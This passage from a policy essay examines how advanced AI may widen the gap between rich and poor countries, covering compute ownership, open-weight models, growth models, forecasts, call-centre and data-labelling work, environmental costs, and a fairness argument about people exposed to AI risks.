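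Owning the chips may not help much either. If a government spends $100 million on chips that lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth about $34 million after three years. The manufacturer keeps its profit on the sale, and local users may still be paying a foreign developer for the model. The host country keeps what it earns from land and electricity, some taxes, and the wages of a fairly small staff.

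A government can reply that it wants a reliable service more than a profit. Countries pay for armies and grain reserves, which earn nothing, because they might need them. On this view, a modest public data centre is a kind of insurance, because it could keep the hospitals and the tax office running during a dispute with a supplier. This is a good reason to build some local capacity, but not to try to match the leaders. The data centre would also need a model that still works if the supplier withdraws.

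Being able to change suppliers may be a cheaper protection than owning everything. Fudan University recommends that agreements with foreign partners include clauses against being locked in to one supplier. A ministry that can move its records and software from an American cloud to a French or Chinese one within a week is hard to threaten. This protection fails if all the suppliers come from one country or their governments act together.

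### Whether countries need to train their own models

Only a few companies can afford to train leading models. *Options and Motivations* puts the cost of the compute used to train GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million, and cites a forecast that a single training run may cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. The UN panel accepts that individual states are increasingly unable to develop advanced AI alone, and that doing so would take coalitions that pool money, compute, energy, data and talent.

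A coalition could probably afford one attempt at training a model. Split among WAICO's 38 countries, $1 billion is about $26 million each. But they would also need a team as good as those at the leading companies, and would have to pay again for each new model. Because open-weight models are so close behind closed ones, a coalition could easily spend $1 billion on a model worse than one it could have downloaded for free.

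Open-weight models are the best reply to the objection that frontier training is out of reach. A country can run one on its own chips, train it further in its own languages and keep using it whatever happens abroad. India's government has made open models a core part of its national AI programme. Running a large model for millions of people still takes a great deal of compute, but it costs much less than developing one.

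A country that relies on open models still depends partly on their developers. Nobody can take Kimi K3.1 Pro away from a country that has a copy, but its Chinese maker could decide not to publish the next version. If other developers did the same, a country that was three months behind would be fifteen months behind a year later. Companies may stop publishing because they want the income, or governments may stop them for safety reasons, as Plan A recommends for the most advanced models. A country that depends on open models therefore has reason to train engineers who could keep developing the last one published, even if they could not keep pace with the leaders.

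Neighbouring countries could share the cost of these engineers and the chips they need. In a commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that developing countries pool finance for shared infrastructure. A small country might need thousands of chips for a month to adapt a model and very few for the rest of the year, so several countries could make much better use of the same equipment by taking turns.

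Pooling, however, makes countries depend on their neighbours. If a shared West African data centre were in Ghana, the Ghanaian government could cut off Togo. The members could reduce this risk by splitting the equipment between two or three countries and agreeing in advance how much computing time each member would get. Fudan University expects loose cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power or data in local languages, rather than a lasting bloc. This seems likely, since Brazil, Kenya and Vietnam would all like cheaper chips but have different languages, suppliers and allies.

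### Access and security

The most serious objection to spreading AI capacity is that it would also spread the ability to do harm. More people could use AI to develop biological weapons or break into computer systems, and the harm could be worst in poor countries, which have the least money to respond. Sharing could also add competitors to the AI race, because a country that was too far behind to compete might join once shared technology narrowed the gap.

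Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to reconcile access with safety. They define benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and combine three policies that people usually discuss separately: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. They also set out what countries need before they can use what they receive. Snoeij also co-wrote the framework, so both critics of dependent "sharing" have supported limits on what countries should receive.

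But enforcing such limits can bring back the dependence that national capacity was supposed to end. A cloud provider can check whether customers are using shared compute to train a dangerous model only by monitoring what they do. Future chips might contain mechanisms that restrict their use, and whoever controlled those mechanisms would have power over every country that bought the chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty involved a similar trade. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions that made the world safer, but the treaty left them permanently unequal to the nuclear powers, and their resentment of this has grown.

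How much access must be restricted for security depends on what a country wants. A system that identifies diseases in cassava leaves needs almost no restrictions. Paying for a Kenyan university to adapt a published open-weight model also adds little danger, because anyone with enough money can already do the same. The security objection is much stronger against handing over the weights of a private model that is better at cyberattacks than any published one, because nobody could take them back. A reasonable compromise, while the danger lasts, is to provide access to such a model over the internet and have the developer block dangerous requests.

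Withholding AI has dangers too. An attacker who can't get the best closed model may have a free open equivalent about six months later. A bank in Nairobi would be safer if it could use the closed model to find and fix its security weaknesses before then. Rivals already share some technology for safety reasons. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions to help prevent collisions. Local expertise can also make AI safer for everyone, because speakers of a neglected language are the most likely to notice that a model will answer a dangerous question in it.

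Countries would find monitoring easier to accept if they helped write the rules and could appeal against being cut off. Few have had the chance to help write rules on AI. A 2024 UN report examined seven major agreements and declarations on AI governance made outside the UN. The G7 members, all rich democracies, were parties to all seven, while 118 countries were parties to none.

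## Whether advanced AI widens the gap between countries

Most countries lack AI capacity of their own, and how much this matters depends partly on how advanced AI affects the world economy. It could help poor countries catch up with rich ones or leave them further behind. The foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls AI a lifeline for developing economies, while a later chapter finds a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries. Both can be true, because a country can become richer and still fall further behind.

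Whether the gap widens also depends on how one measures it. If average incomes are $2,000 in one country and $50,000 in another and both double, the ratio between them stays at 25, but the difference grows from $48,000 to $96,000. Economists usually use the ratio to judge whether countries are converging.

### How poor countries catch up

Rich countries already use the best equipment and methods, so they grow mainly by inventing better ones. Poor countries can grow faster by importing what already exists and putting underused workers to work with it, which is called catch-up growth. A weaver who moves from a handloom to a power loom, for example, produces far more cloth without anyone inventing anything new. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell writes that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years.

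Poorer countries do not automatically catch up with richer ones. According to the World Bank, Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. A country needs schools, electricity and reliable institutions to benefit much from imported machines.

When it has these, capital (equipment, buildings and other productive assets) yields more where it is scarce. Economists often approximate output per worker, y, from capital per worker, k, like this:

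y = k^(1/3)

Suppose a rich country has eight times as much capital per worker as a poor one but produces only twice as much with it. Each unit of capital then yields four times as much in the poor country. If both countries save a fifth of their income, the poor country's capital grows four times as fast, and the gap closes.

### If machines could do all the work

Catch-up growth works because capital and labour are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A carpenter's first hammer is very useful, but a third is almost useless. Substitutes, by contrast, can do each other's job. A restaurant that buys a dishwashing machine has less need of someone to wash dishes.

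*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy over the past half century. Their most abundant resource is labour, which loses value if machines can replace it. AI may also reduce the need for raw materials, which many of these countries export, and create markets in which a few winners, mostly in rich countries, take nearly everything.

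Trammell and Patel apply the argument to full automation, where machines do all the work. Importing capital would no longer make idle workers productive, so the main source of catch-up growth would disappear. Each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. In the example above, suppose that a unit of capital now yields 0.3 units of income a year in both countries. If each saves a fifth of its income, capital grows by 6% a year in both, and the rich country, which was twice as rich before automation, becomes and stays eight times as rich. Full automation would therefore widen the gap and then keep it constant, though perhaps the gap would widen by less than this, because real countries also differ in technology and institutions.

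Poor countries would still have some ways to catch up. A poor country that saved 40% of its income while the rich country saved 20% would close the eightfold gap in about 38 years. But saving 40% of a very low income is hard, and Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more than the poor and to earn higher returns.

Foreign investment would help poor countries less than it seems to. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere, so a German company might build one in Malawi. Malawi's output would rise, but most of the factory's income would go to Germany.

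Natural resources are a better hope for countries that have the right ones. Trammell and Patel estimate that resource owners receive about 5% of world income, so owning every mine and oilfield would not make the poorest countries rich. Foreigners also own much of these resources, including about half of South Africa's. Resource owners' share of income could rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world and land became scarce. Chad and Niger could benefit because they have a lot of sunny land, but this might take a long time, and industry in space could compete with them.

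### Doubts about full replacement

Most evidence from the past suggests that capital and labour are complements. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital per worker grows by a factor of m, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes by a factor of:

m^((σ − 1) / σ)

If capital starts with a third of all income and capital per worker then grows sixteenfold, capital's share falls to 3% when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, because there are far more machines than people can use. When σ is 2, the share rises to 67%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They argue that AI will eventually change this because a capable robot, unlike a hammer, does not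 need a person to use it.

They also accept that if people remained essential for some important goods and services, demand for labour could soar and labour's share of income could even rise. Full replacement is therefore a hard condition to meet, since AI that did 95% of today's work might leave workers better paid than ever for the remaining 5%. Higher pay would not necessarily restore catch-up growth, though, because the remaining jobs might be hard to export. For example, if Danes insisted on human nurses, a nurse in Ethiopia would benefit only by moving to Denmark.

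The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI will soon have large effects. He expects it to struggle with complex tasks that depend on context, according to a summary from RIETI, a Japanese research institute. He estimates that AI will raise American productivity by only 0.66% over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on total employment, although others found less demand for young workers in exposed jobs. These studies show that AI had not replaced labour on a large scale in the period they cover, but it has improved a great deal since then and could still replace it later.

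### Converging wages and diverging incomes

AI may replace office workers well before robots can replace farmhands and bricklayers. The Heckscher-Ohlin model, a standard model of trade, can be used to predict how this would affect the gap between countries. In this model, countries export goods that rely on whatever they have in abundance, so a country with many engineers exports medicines and one with many less educated workers exports shoes. Because the goods sell at the same prices everywhere, trade equalises the pay of each kind of worker across countries, and one country is richer than another only because a larger share of its workers are skilled.

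Imagine a world of 100 people, with 20 in a rich North and 80 in a poor South. Skilled workers earn 3 and unskilled workers earn 1. In the North 70% of people are skilled, and in the South 10% are. Now suppose that AI can do all skilled work. Skilled workers lose their advantage, while unskilled workers gain because cheap design, accounting and management make their own work more valuable. Everyone ends up with a wage of, say, 2. There are also AI rents of 200, of which the North owns 80%:

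| Average per person | North | South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before AI, all from wages | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Wages after AI | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AI rents | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Income after AI | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

Wages converge completely, but the income gap doubles. The South falls behind even though it becomes more than twice as rich as before.

To keep the ratio at 2, the South would need to own about 53% of the rents. This figure rises as rents grow relative to wages. Once nearly all income comes from rents, a region keeps its relative position only if its share of the rents equals its share of world income before AI:

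(80 × 1.2) / (80 × 1.2 + 20 × 2.4) = 96 / 144 = 2/3

The South would need a large share of AI rents because most people live there. Making everyone equally rich would require giving it 80% of the rents. The actual income gap is much wider than two to one, so low- and middle-income countries receive a little under 40% of world income at market exchange rates. They would therefore need almost 40% of AI rents just to avoid falling further behind. Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world's AI compute, by far the largest share among these countries.

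Ownership matters less if competition drives down the rents. If AI can supply unlimited skilled work and many companies sell it, the price should fall towards the cost of chips and electricity, and the gains go to users instead of owners. In the example, the gap between the two regions stays the same if rents are 22% of world income, narrows if they are lower, and closes if they disappear. Nordhaus's finding about innovators makes low rents plausible for model developers, but the owners of scarce chips, power stations and land could still earn high rents.

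The model assumes that skills explain the entire gap between countries, when they explain only about half of it, and it leaves out saving and growth. Its result also depends on which workers AI replaces. If AI mainly makes engineers and lawyers more productive, the North gains more because it has more of them. If robots replace unskilled workers first, wages in the North and South also diverge. So the model fits a period in which AI does most office work and people still do most physical work, while Trammell and Patel's argument fits a later period in which machines do both. Wages in the South might gain on those in the North for some years before the South loses its main way of catching up.

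### What the institutions forecast

The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025* finds milder versions of the same two forces. In its simulations, the pay of skilled workers falls by 3 to 4% relative to that of unskilled workers, while the return on capital rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages.

Other institutions also expect AI to help rich countries more than poor ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, combines three differences between countries: how many of their industries can use AI, how well prepared they are to adopt it, and whether they have access to the necessary data and technology. The United Nations Development Programme's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse half a century of convergence between countries. *The Next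 Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) argues that this could happen because rich countries can make better use of AI and can afford to retrain the workers it displaces.

| Institution | Why poorer countries gain less | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Fewer jobs where AI is useful, and slower adoption | In the most optimistic case for the 2020s, yearly growth rises from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones |
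| IMF (Cerutti and colleagues) | Less suitable industries, preparation and access | AI adds more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries |
| WTO | Weaker digital infrastructure and technology | By 2040, AI raises incomes by 14% in high-income, 11% in middle-income and 8% in low-income economies |
| UNDP | Weaker skills, computing power and government | Inequality between countries could rise, by an unstated amount |

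These figures are less alarming than the accompanying warnings. In the World Bank's most optimistic case, developing economies still grow faster than advanced ones, by 1.3 percentage points a year instead of 2.9. The gap would keep narrowing, but at less than half the speed, and even more slowly per person because poor countries' populations are growing faster. Most of the 2020s have also passed, so the forecast is more useful as an estimate of AI's yearly effect than as a prediction of the decade's average growth.

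The WTO's gains of 14% for high-income countries and 8% for low-income countries would increase the ratio between their incomes by under 6% in fifteen years. Ordinary catch-up growth of 0.4 percentage points a year would cancel this out. Low-income countries gain 15% in the WTO's most hopeful scenario for them. But as Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues explain in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, this scenario changes two things at once: poor countries get better infrastructure and technology, and the world moves from "advanced AI", which mostly helps highly skilled workers, to "basic AI", which helps everyone else. Better policy in poor countries could bring about only the first change, so the 15% probably overstates what they can achieve by themselves.

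Cerutti and colleagues find that better preparation and access would narrow the gap between countries but probably not close it. *Heterogeneous Bribery, Technology Choice, and Capital Accumulation* (2025) is even less hopeful. In its model, firms worldwide get generative AI for free, and poor countries catch up somewhat in equipment and modern technology, but the gaps in output and consumption grow. Because the model holds bribery constant, this result suggests that free access to AI cannot make up for bad institutions.

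None of the numerical forecasts describes an economy in which machines do most of the work. The WTO expects AI to make the world 12 to 13% richer by 2040, less than one extra percentage point of growth a year. The institutions expect poor countries to fall behind because they use too little AI, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to lose because AI makes their labour less valuable, which could happen however much AI they use. More training and better internet access would address the institutions' concern but not Korinek and Stiglitz's.

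### Who uses AI now

The World Bank estimates that by April 2025, almost 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Internet users in rich countries were thus about 36 times as likely to use it as those in the poorest. Differences in jobs can't explain a gap this large, because the share of work where AI could be useful is only about three times as high in rich countries. The adoption figures come from web traffic, which misses most AI use in China and may count people in rich countries more than once, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

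Other measures show the same pattern. Anthropic (2025) found that people in richer countries use its Claude models more. Use was 4.6 times what population would predict in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, but only about 5% do in many low-income countries. It also reports that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, which is possible because these countries have most of the world's people and a few, such as China and India, have very many users.

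The gap between countries is smaller among businesses. The World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms and found that about 20% of those in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria used AI about as often as American ones. The gap was proportionally wider for more advanced uses, such as AI agents and automated workflows, at 10% compared with 24%. The survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the survey left out most workers in the places where adoption is probably lowest.

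Earlier technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people used them grew. The same could happen with AI if Nigerian firms use chatbots for letters and translation while American firms reorganise their work around AI agents. Models' poor performance in African languages adds to the problem. According to the World Bank, ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria. On average, language models are about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French.

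The World Bank expects the gap in AI adoption between high-income countries and all others to widen from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035, even as use in the other countries rises more than tenfold. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains to slower adoption and one-third to the kinds of jobs people do. If this is right, faster adoption could remove most of that difference.

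A country can also profit from AI by supplying the industry. Low- and middle-income countries account for about a third of exports of goods such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment. Among them, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand sell the most. Malaysia might therefore catch up with rich countries while Malawi falls behind both. An average for all developing countries would not show this difference.

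### Trials in low-income settings

AI should be especially useful where experts are scarce, and some trials support this. In Ghana, an AI tutor called Rori taught mathematics by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that pupils gained nearly a full year of learning for as little as $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical imaging let clinics screen 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers as much as $560 each.

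In a less encouraging trial in Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI mentor that answered questions about running a firm. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but struggling ones did worse. The weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it did not suit their business, while the stronger ones asked for more specific help and used it better. If the same happens between countries, AI could widen the gap even if they all have equal access to it.

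These trials are weak evidence about whole economies. A pupil who learns more mathematics may earn more only years later, and only if there are jobs that reward it. An institution's report is also more likely to include successful projects than failed ones. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. Rich countries are also gaining from AI, and studies of office work there, mostly with older models, found improvements of 6 to 88% on particular tasks. To narrow the gap, a poor country needs larger gains than rich countries get, across its whole economy and not just in a few clinics and schools.

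### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Better evidence on adoption would test the institutions' forecasts most directly. Researchers could give AI tools to randomly chosen farms, market traders and small workshops in several poor countries and follow their incomes for years. This would reveal more than counting users, which doesn't distinguish someone who translates one letter a month from a company that runs on AI agents. If the recipients gained as much as similar businesses in rich countries, the main problem would be access. If most gained little even with training, as the weaker Kenyan businesses did, spreading AI faster would not close the gap.

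Prices and profits would show whether AI rents are likely to last. If the price of a given quality of AI work keeps falling towards the cost of chips and electricity, and chipmakers' profits shrink too, users everywhere will receive most of the gains. If profits stay high, the division of gains between countries will depend partly on who owns the companies. Statisticians should then compare countries by national income, which counts what residents earn, and not only by GDP, which also counts what a foreign-owned data centre or factory produces.

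The best measure of whether catch-up growth is ending may be the cost of a robot compared with the wage of a worker in a poor country. A garment worker on the minimum wage in Bangladesh earns a little over $100 a month, or about 50 cents an hour. A robot that sewed as fast as a person and ran for 30,000 hours would have to cost less than $15,000, including power and repairs, to be cheaper. American factories would switch to robots at a much higher price, so American companies might stop buying from Bangladesh before Bangladeshi factories had any reason to automate. Falling investment in new factories in low-wage countries, while robot sales rose in rich ones, would be an early sign that Korinek and Stiglitz are right. If companies kept building factories where wages are low even as robots became cheap and capable, labour and capital would still be complements, and poor countries could go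 on catching up.

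## Who bears the costs and the risks

Only some of the people who bear AI's costs and risks receive anything in return. Forecasts of national income add gains and losses together, so they may not show the loss to a call-centre agent in Cebu whose job goes to a chatbot.

### Call centres

For more than a decade, call centres were one of the most reliable ways into office work in poorer countries. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls between 2009 and the start of that run. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing does not prove that chatbots caused it, but in middle-income countries call-centre employment used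 to move in step with other office work, and since ChatGPT appeared it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

Few former call-centre workers move into the better jobs that are growing. Of those who changed occupation, 10.8% went into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

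The Philippines seems to be an exception. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports industry association figures of 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, with a forecast of 1.73 million for 2026. The world total could still fall if, for example, American companies closed call centres in Ohio and expanded those in Manila by less. AI might even help Manila, since language tools make it easier to hire abroad. Fortune cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

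Still, the Philippine outsourcing industry as a whole cut its employment target for 2028 in July 2026, from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, as Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox*. It employed 1.9 million people in 2025, so the low end of the new range would mean a loss of jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out that the old target was already ambitious, and that industry totals cannot isolate AI's effect, because firms might have hired more people without it. The article also cites a study in which support staff resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. At that rate, a call centre needs 13% fewer people for the same work, and keeps all its staff only if demand rises by 15%.

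If a chatbot replaces call-centre agents in the Philippines, most of the savings go to shareholders and customers abroad. The workers who lose their jobs receive none of the savings, and the Philippine government has to find the money for retraining elsewhere. Philippine firms can also put staff on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people, some of whom blame the loss of a contract with Verizon. AI may have had nothing to do with that case, but it shows that workers can bear the loss when a foreign client leaves.

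### Data labelling

AI also creates jobs in poor countries, but some of these jobs are burdens. Data labellers mark up images, text and video so that models can learn from them, and content moderators look for material that a model or website should not show. Pidoux and Kgomo (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found such work in 43 of 55 African countries, involving 17 major firms that mainly serve North American and European clients.

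Two surveys of Kenyan data workers found fairly similar pay. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 people in December 2025 and found that they most commonly earned $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), 57 workers had earned about $200 from their main job in the previous month. Both surveys reached people through workers' organisations, which may attract those with complaints. The second also took place during mass layoffs, in which more than 1,000 people lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with the Nairobi company Sama.

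The labelling company Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the local minimum wage. This may well be true, but pay at that level can still be too low to live on. In WageIndicator's survey, 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover their living and working costs.

The psychological harm is harder to price. Of the 134 workers that Wilson and colleagues surveyed, 89 saw graphic content at work, 60 of them every day. Those who saw more of it did not earn more. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labelled pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job posing as an AI sex chatbot. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental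 health care. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya that recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm. Scale AI says it warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers them mental health support.

### Minerals, electricity, water and waste

AI's use of minerals, power and water is easy to exaggerate, because the usual figures cover all data centres or all electronics.

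Data centres use copper to carry power, and an often-quoted industry figure is 27 tonnes for each megawatt of capacity. At that rate, the 29.6 gigawatts of AI data centres that Stanford HAI counted in 2025 contain about 800,000 tonnes, or roughly two weeks' output from the world's copper mines. Cobalt, which comes mostly from the Democratic Republic of Congo, goes mainly into cars and phones, and many of the batteries that back up data centres contain none. Mining companies pay wages to their workers and royalties to governments, but people who live downstream of a mine often get only the pollution.

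Electricity is a larger burden and is growing faster. The IEA expects data centres' consumption to rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in 2025 at 17%, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole. BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025* reports 50% growth for AI-focused data centres alone. Data centres as a whole used about 70 TWh more than in 2024. Unless other data centres cut their consumption, AI-focused ones added no more than that, so their 50% rise took them from at most 140 TWh to at most 210, less than 1% of the world's electricity. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main causes of growth in demand, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

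The local effects can be much greater. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a data centre Microsoft is building in Wisconsin will use as much electricity as 3.3 million Wisconsin households would, which is more households than the state has. People nearby may gain some jobs and tax revenue, but they could also pay higher electricity bills if the utility spreads the cost of new power lines over all its customers.

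The emissions affect people who get neither the jobs nor the tax revenue. At the world average of 473 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 210 TWh produces about 100 million tonnes a year, roughly 0.25% of emissions from energy. If each tonne does $200 of damage, close to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, the total is $20 billion a year. A farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood more often bears part of that cost without any payment from AI companies.

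Stanford HAI estimates that GPT-4o may use more water in a year than 1.2 million people drink. People drink only about two litres a day, so this is roughly enough to irrigate 90 hectares of crops for a year. Using that much water would matter little in a wet region but could matter a great deal in a town whose wells are running dry.

AI has added little to electronic waste so far. Wilson and colleagues put the total at 64 million tons in 2022, rising to 82 million by 2030, including discarded phones and refrigerators. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so scrapping the equivalent of all the world's 17.1 million H100s at once would produce around 280,000 tonnes, less than 0.5% of a year's total. Racks and cooling equipment would add to this, and chips go out of date quickly. Some of the waste will end up with informal recyclers, who earn money from the copper they extract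 by burning cables but get no compensation for breathing the smoke.

### The argument from imposed risk

Bostrom's common good principle relies partly on the idea that people exposed to a risk, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI takeover, deserve part of the reward. Written out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. Building advanced AI puts nearly everyone at some risk of death or other grave loss.
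2. Most of these people have not agreed to the risk and cannot escape it.
3. Nobody may put others at serious risk without their agreement, unless the others gain enough to make the risk worthwhile or have a fair say in the decision.
4. Whoever builds advanced AI therefore owes the people at risk a share of the gain, a say, or both.

The first premise does not require a high probability, since even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to about 820,000 expected deaths. Many AI researchers think the danger is far greater. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

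It is hard to deny the second premise. Someone in Bolivia can refuse to use a chatbot but cannot refuse a pandemic.

One objection to the third premise is that drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without paying them or asking their permission. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people who impose similar risks on each other have no complaint, but that someone who imposes a much greater risk than they face in return should compensate those they injure. Most drivers are also pedestrians, so the risks of driving are largely mutual. But a runaway AI built in California could endanger Bolivia, which imposes no comparable risk on California.

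Even a defender of strong property rights has reason to accept this premise, since those rights begin with a person's own body. Nozick asked why people may not harm others and then compensate them. Part of the answer was that compensation alone leaves the person who did the harm with the whole gain, which a voluntary deal would have divided. Suppose imposing a risk is worth $10,000 to a developer, and a Bolivian would accept it for $1,000. Compensation would be $1,000, but if the developer had needed permission, the price could have been anywhere between $1,000 and $10,000. This supports giving people who bear the risk a share of the gain beyond compensation, but it doesn't determine how much.

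A developer might object that it adds little to the risk because rivals would build the same system anyway. That may reduce what one company owes, but the developers together still create the whole risk. Basing claims to AI's benefits on exposure to risk also, oddly, gives a Swiss banker as strong a claim as a fisher in Madagascar, because both could die, and gives neither of them any claim to the benefits of perfectly safe AI.

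### Cheap services without a vote

Suppose that Uruguay gets excellent AI tutors, doctors and translators at very low prices, but has no vote on how anyone builds AI. If Uruguayans gain more from the services than they lose from the risk, they seem to have no grounds for complaint under the third premise.

Yet developers also choose how much risk to take. Suppose they could deliver these services in 2030 with a 2% risk of catastrophe, or in 2035 with a 0.5% risk. Uruguay might prefer either option to having no AI but still much prefer the slower one. A company racing to be first would probably choose the faster one, and it would be judging a risk to others that it stood to profit from taking. Making the services cheap would not remove this conflict of interest. Using them also does not count as agreeing to the risk, because Uruguayans would face the same risk if they used none.

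Giving every country a say in the risks cannot mean giving each one a veto. One government could then block a malaria vaccine that everyone else wanted, and the people who died waiting for it would not have agreed to that either. It would be more reasonable to let countries vote on how much risk is acceptable and see the results of safety tests. Uruguay could still lose the vote and bear a risk it had opposed, so it would also need a share of the gain. The argument therefore supports giving countries both a say in the risks and a share of the gain, except where the gain is so large and the risk so small that hardly anyone would object.

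### Whether money can compensate for a risk of death

People routinely accept small risks of death in exchange for money. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, or $13 for a one-in-a-million risk, based largely on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If Uruguayans asked for a quarter as much, compensating them for a one-in-a-thousand risk would cost about $3,000 per person.

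The price does not simply grow in proportion to the risk, because money is no use to the dead. Let a person's present life be worth 1, death be worth 0, and the best life that any amount of money could buy be worth B. No payment can compensate for a risk larger than:

1 − 1/B

If unlimited wealth would make someone's life only 25% better, the most risk they could reasonably accept in exchange for it is 20%. A very poor person's life may improve much more, so the poorest people might reasonably accept more risk than the richest. But they would be accepting it because they were poor, which makes the bargain uncomfortable.

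Medicine might be better compensation than money for the risks of AI. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If AI halved that rate for twenty years, an average person's chance of dying in that time would fall by about 7 percentage points. Someone who cared only about surviving those two decades could accept a catastrophic risk of up to about 7%, provided the medicines reached them.

Two difficulties remain. Compensation has to be paid before a catastrophe, because afterwards there may be nobody left to pay or receive it. Most people also care about more than their own survival. A parent might accept a dangerous job for higher pay, but would not accept the same danger to their child for the same pay, let alone to everyone the child will ever know.

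### Small costs and signed contracts

Pointing out that the costs are small compared with the gains is a good reply to these complaints when the same people bear the costs and receive the gains. A household that pays $20 more for electricity and saves $200 through AI has little to complain about. But it is a poor reply to the agent in Cebu, whose loss does not shrink because an American customer pays less. It is also a poor reply when the risk is death, because the loss to those who die is large however much the survivors gain. Small total costs also make compensation easier to afford. If a million data workers earned $250 a month, doubling their pay would cost $3 billion a year, less than half of 1% of what the biggest American technology companies expect to spend on computing clusters this year.

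The other reply, that the people concerned accepted the costs by contract, holds for a labeller who knew what the job involved, had other decent options and could leave without hardship. Many Kenyan labellers may well prefer the work to the alternatives, so closing the industry would hurt them. But Wilson and colleagues cite a 67% unemployment rate among Kenyans aged 15 to 34, which makes it hard to refuse a task or demand more for it. If these workers could bargain freely, viewing graphic content every day should pay better than sorting photographs of furniture, but in Wilson and colleagues' survey it did not.

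Governments have begun to look beyond what such contracts say. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work that covers the self-employed as well as employees. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains that countries must decide a worker's status by how the work is actually done, not by the written terms alone, and that platforms cannot use intermediaries to escape the rules. The convention binds only countries that ratify it.

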